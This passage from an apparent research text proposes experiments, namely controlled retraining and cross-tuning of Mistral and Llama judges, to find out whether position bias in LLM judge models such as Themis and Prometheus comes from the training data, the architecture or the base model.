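Controlled retraining, with the better answer first in 20%, 50% and 80% of pairs, would be a better test. If the effects add up and the judges learn the shares exactly, the first answer's advantage in the three groups will be

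a − 1.39, a and a + 1.39

where a is whatever remains from pretraining and architecture. If the data matters, the preference should move with the share and may change direction. The middle group would show how much bias remains when the data favours neither position. With reinforcement learning the shifts could be much larger than 1.39, but they should still have opposite signs.

### How data and architecture combine

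Each training pair changes the weights slightly to make the correct verdict more likely. If the first answer wins more often, the changes favouring the second answer won't fully cancel those favouring the first. But training can only build a position preference from components that carry information about order, for example by adjusting an attention head until it favours the more distant answer. The data would then cause the preference, which would affect the verdict through the attention head.

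The same data can also produce different biases in different models. In ordinary training pairs, the first answer always has the label "A", so if the first answer is correct more often, training rewards a preference for the first position and a preference for the letter equally. Which one a judge learns will depend on which is easier for it, given its architecture and earlier training. Architecture mattered in Wu and colleagues' small networks, which could learn to favour the first item but not the last when they had no position encoding.

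Judge training starts from a model that can already assess text to some degree. In Themis, this training seems to have adjusted a mechanism that the base model already had, so a bias could come from the original mechanism, the adjustment or both. Cross-tuning could help to separate these sources. A researcher could train Mistral-7B on the Themis data and Llama-3-8B on the Prometheus data, then check which new judge shows the early preference for a 5 found in Prometheus's intermediate layers. If only the Llama judge shows it, the judging data is the likelier source. If only the Mistral judge does, the source is probably the base model. Separating the effects of the base model's pretraining text and architecture would then require pretraining two small models with different architectures on the same text.
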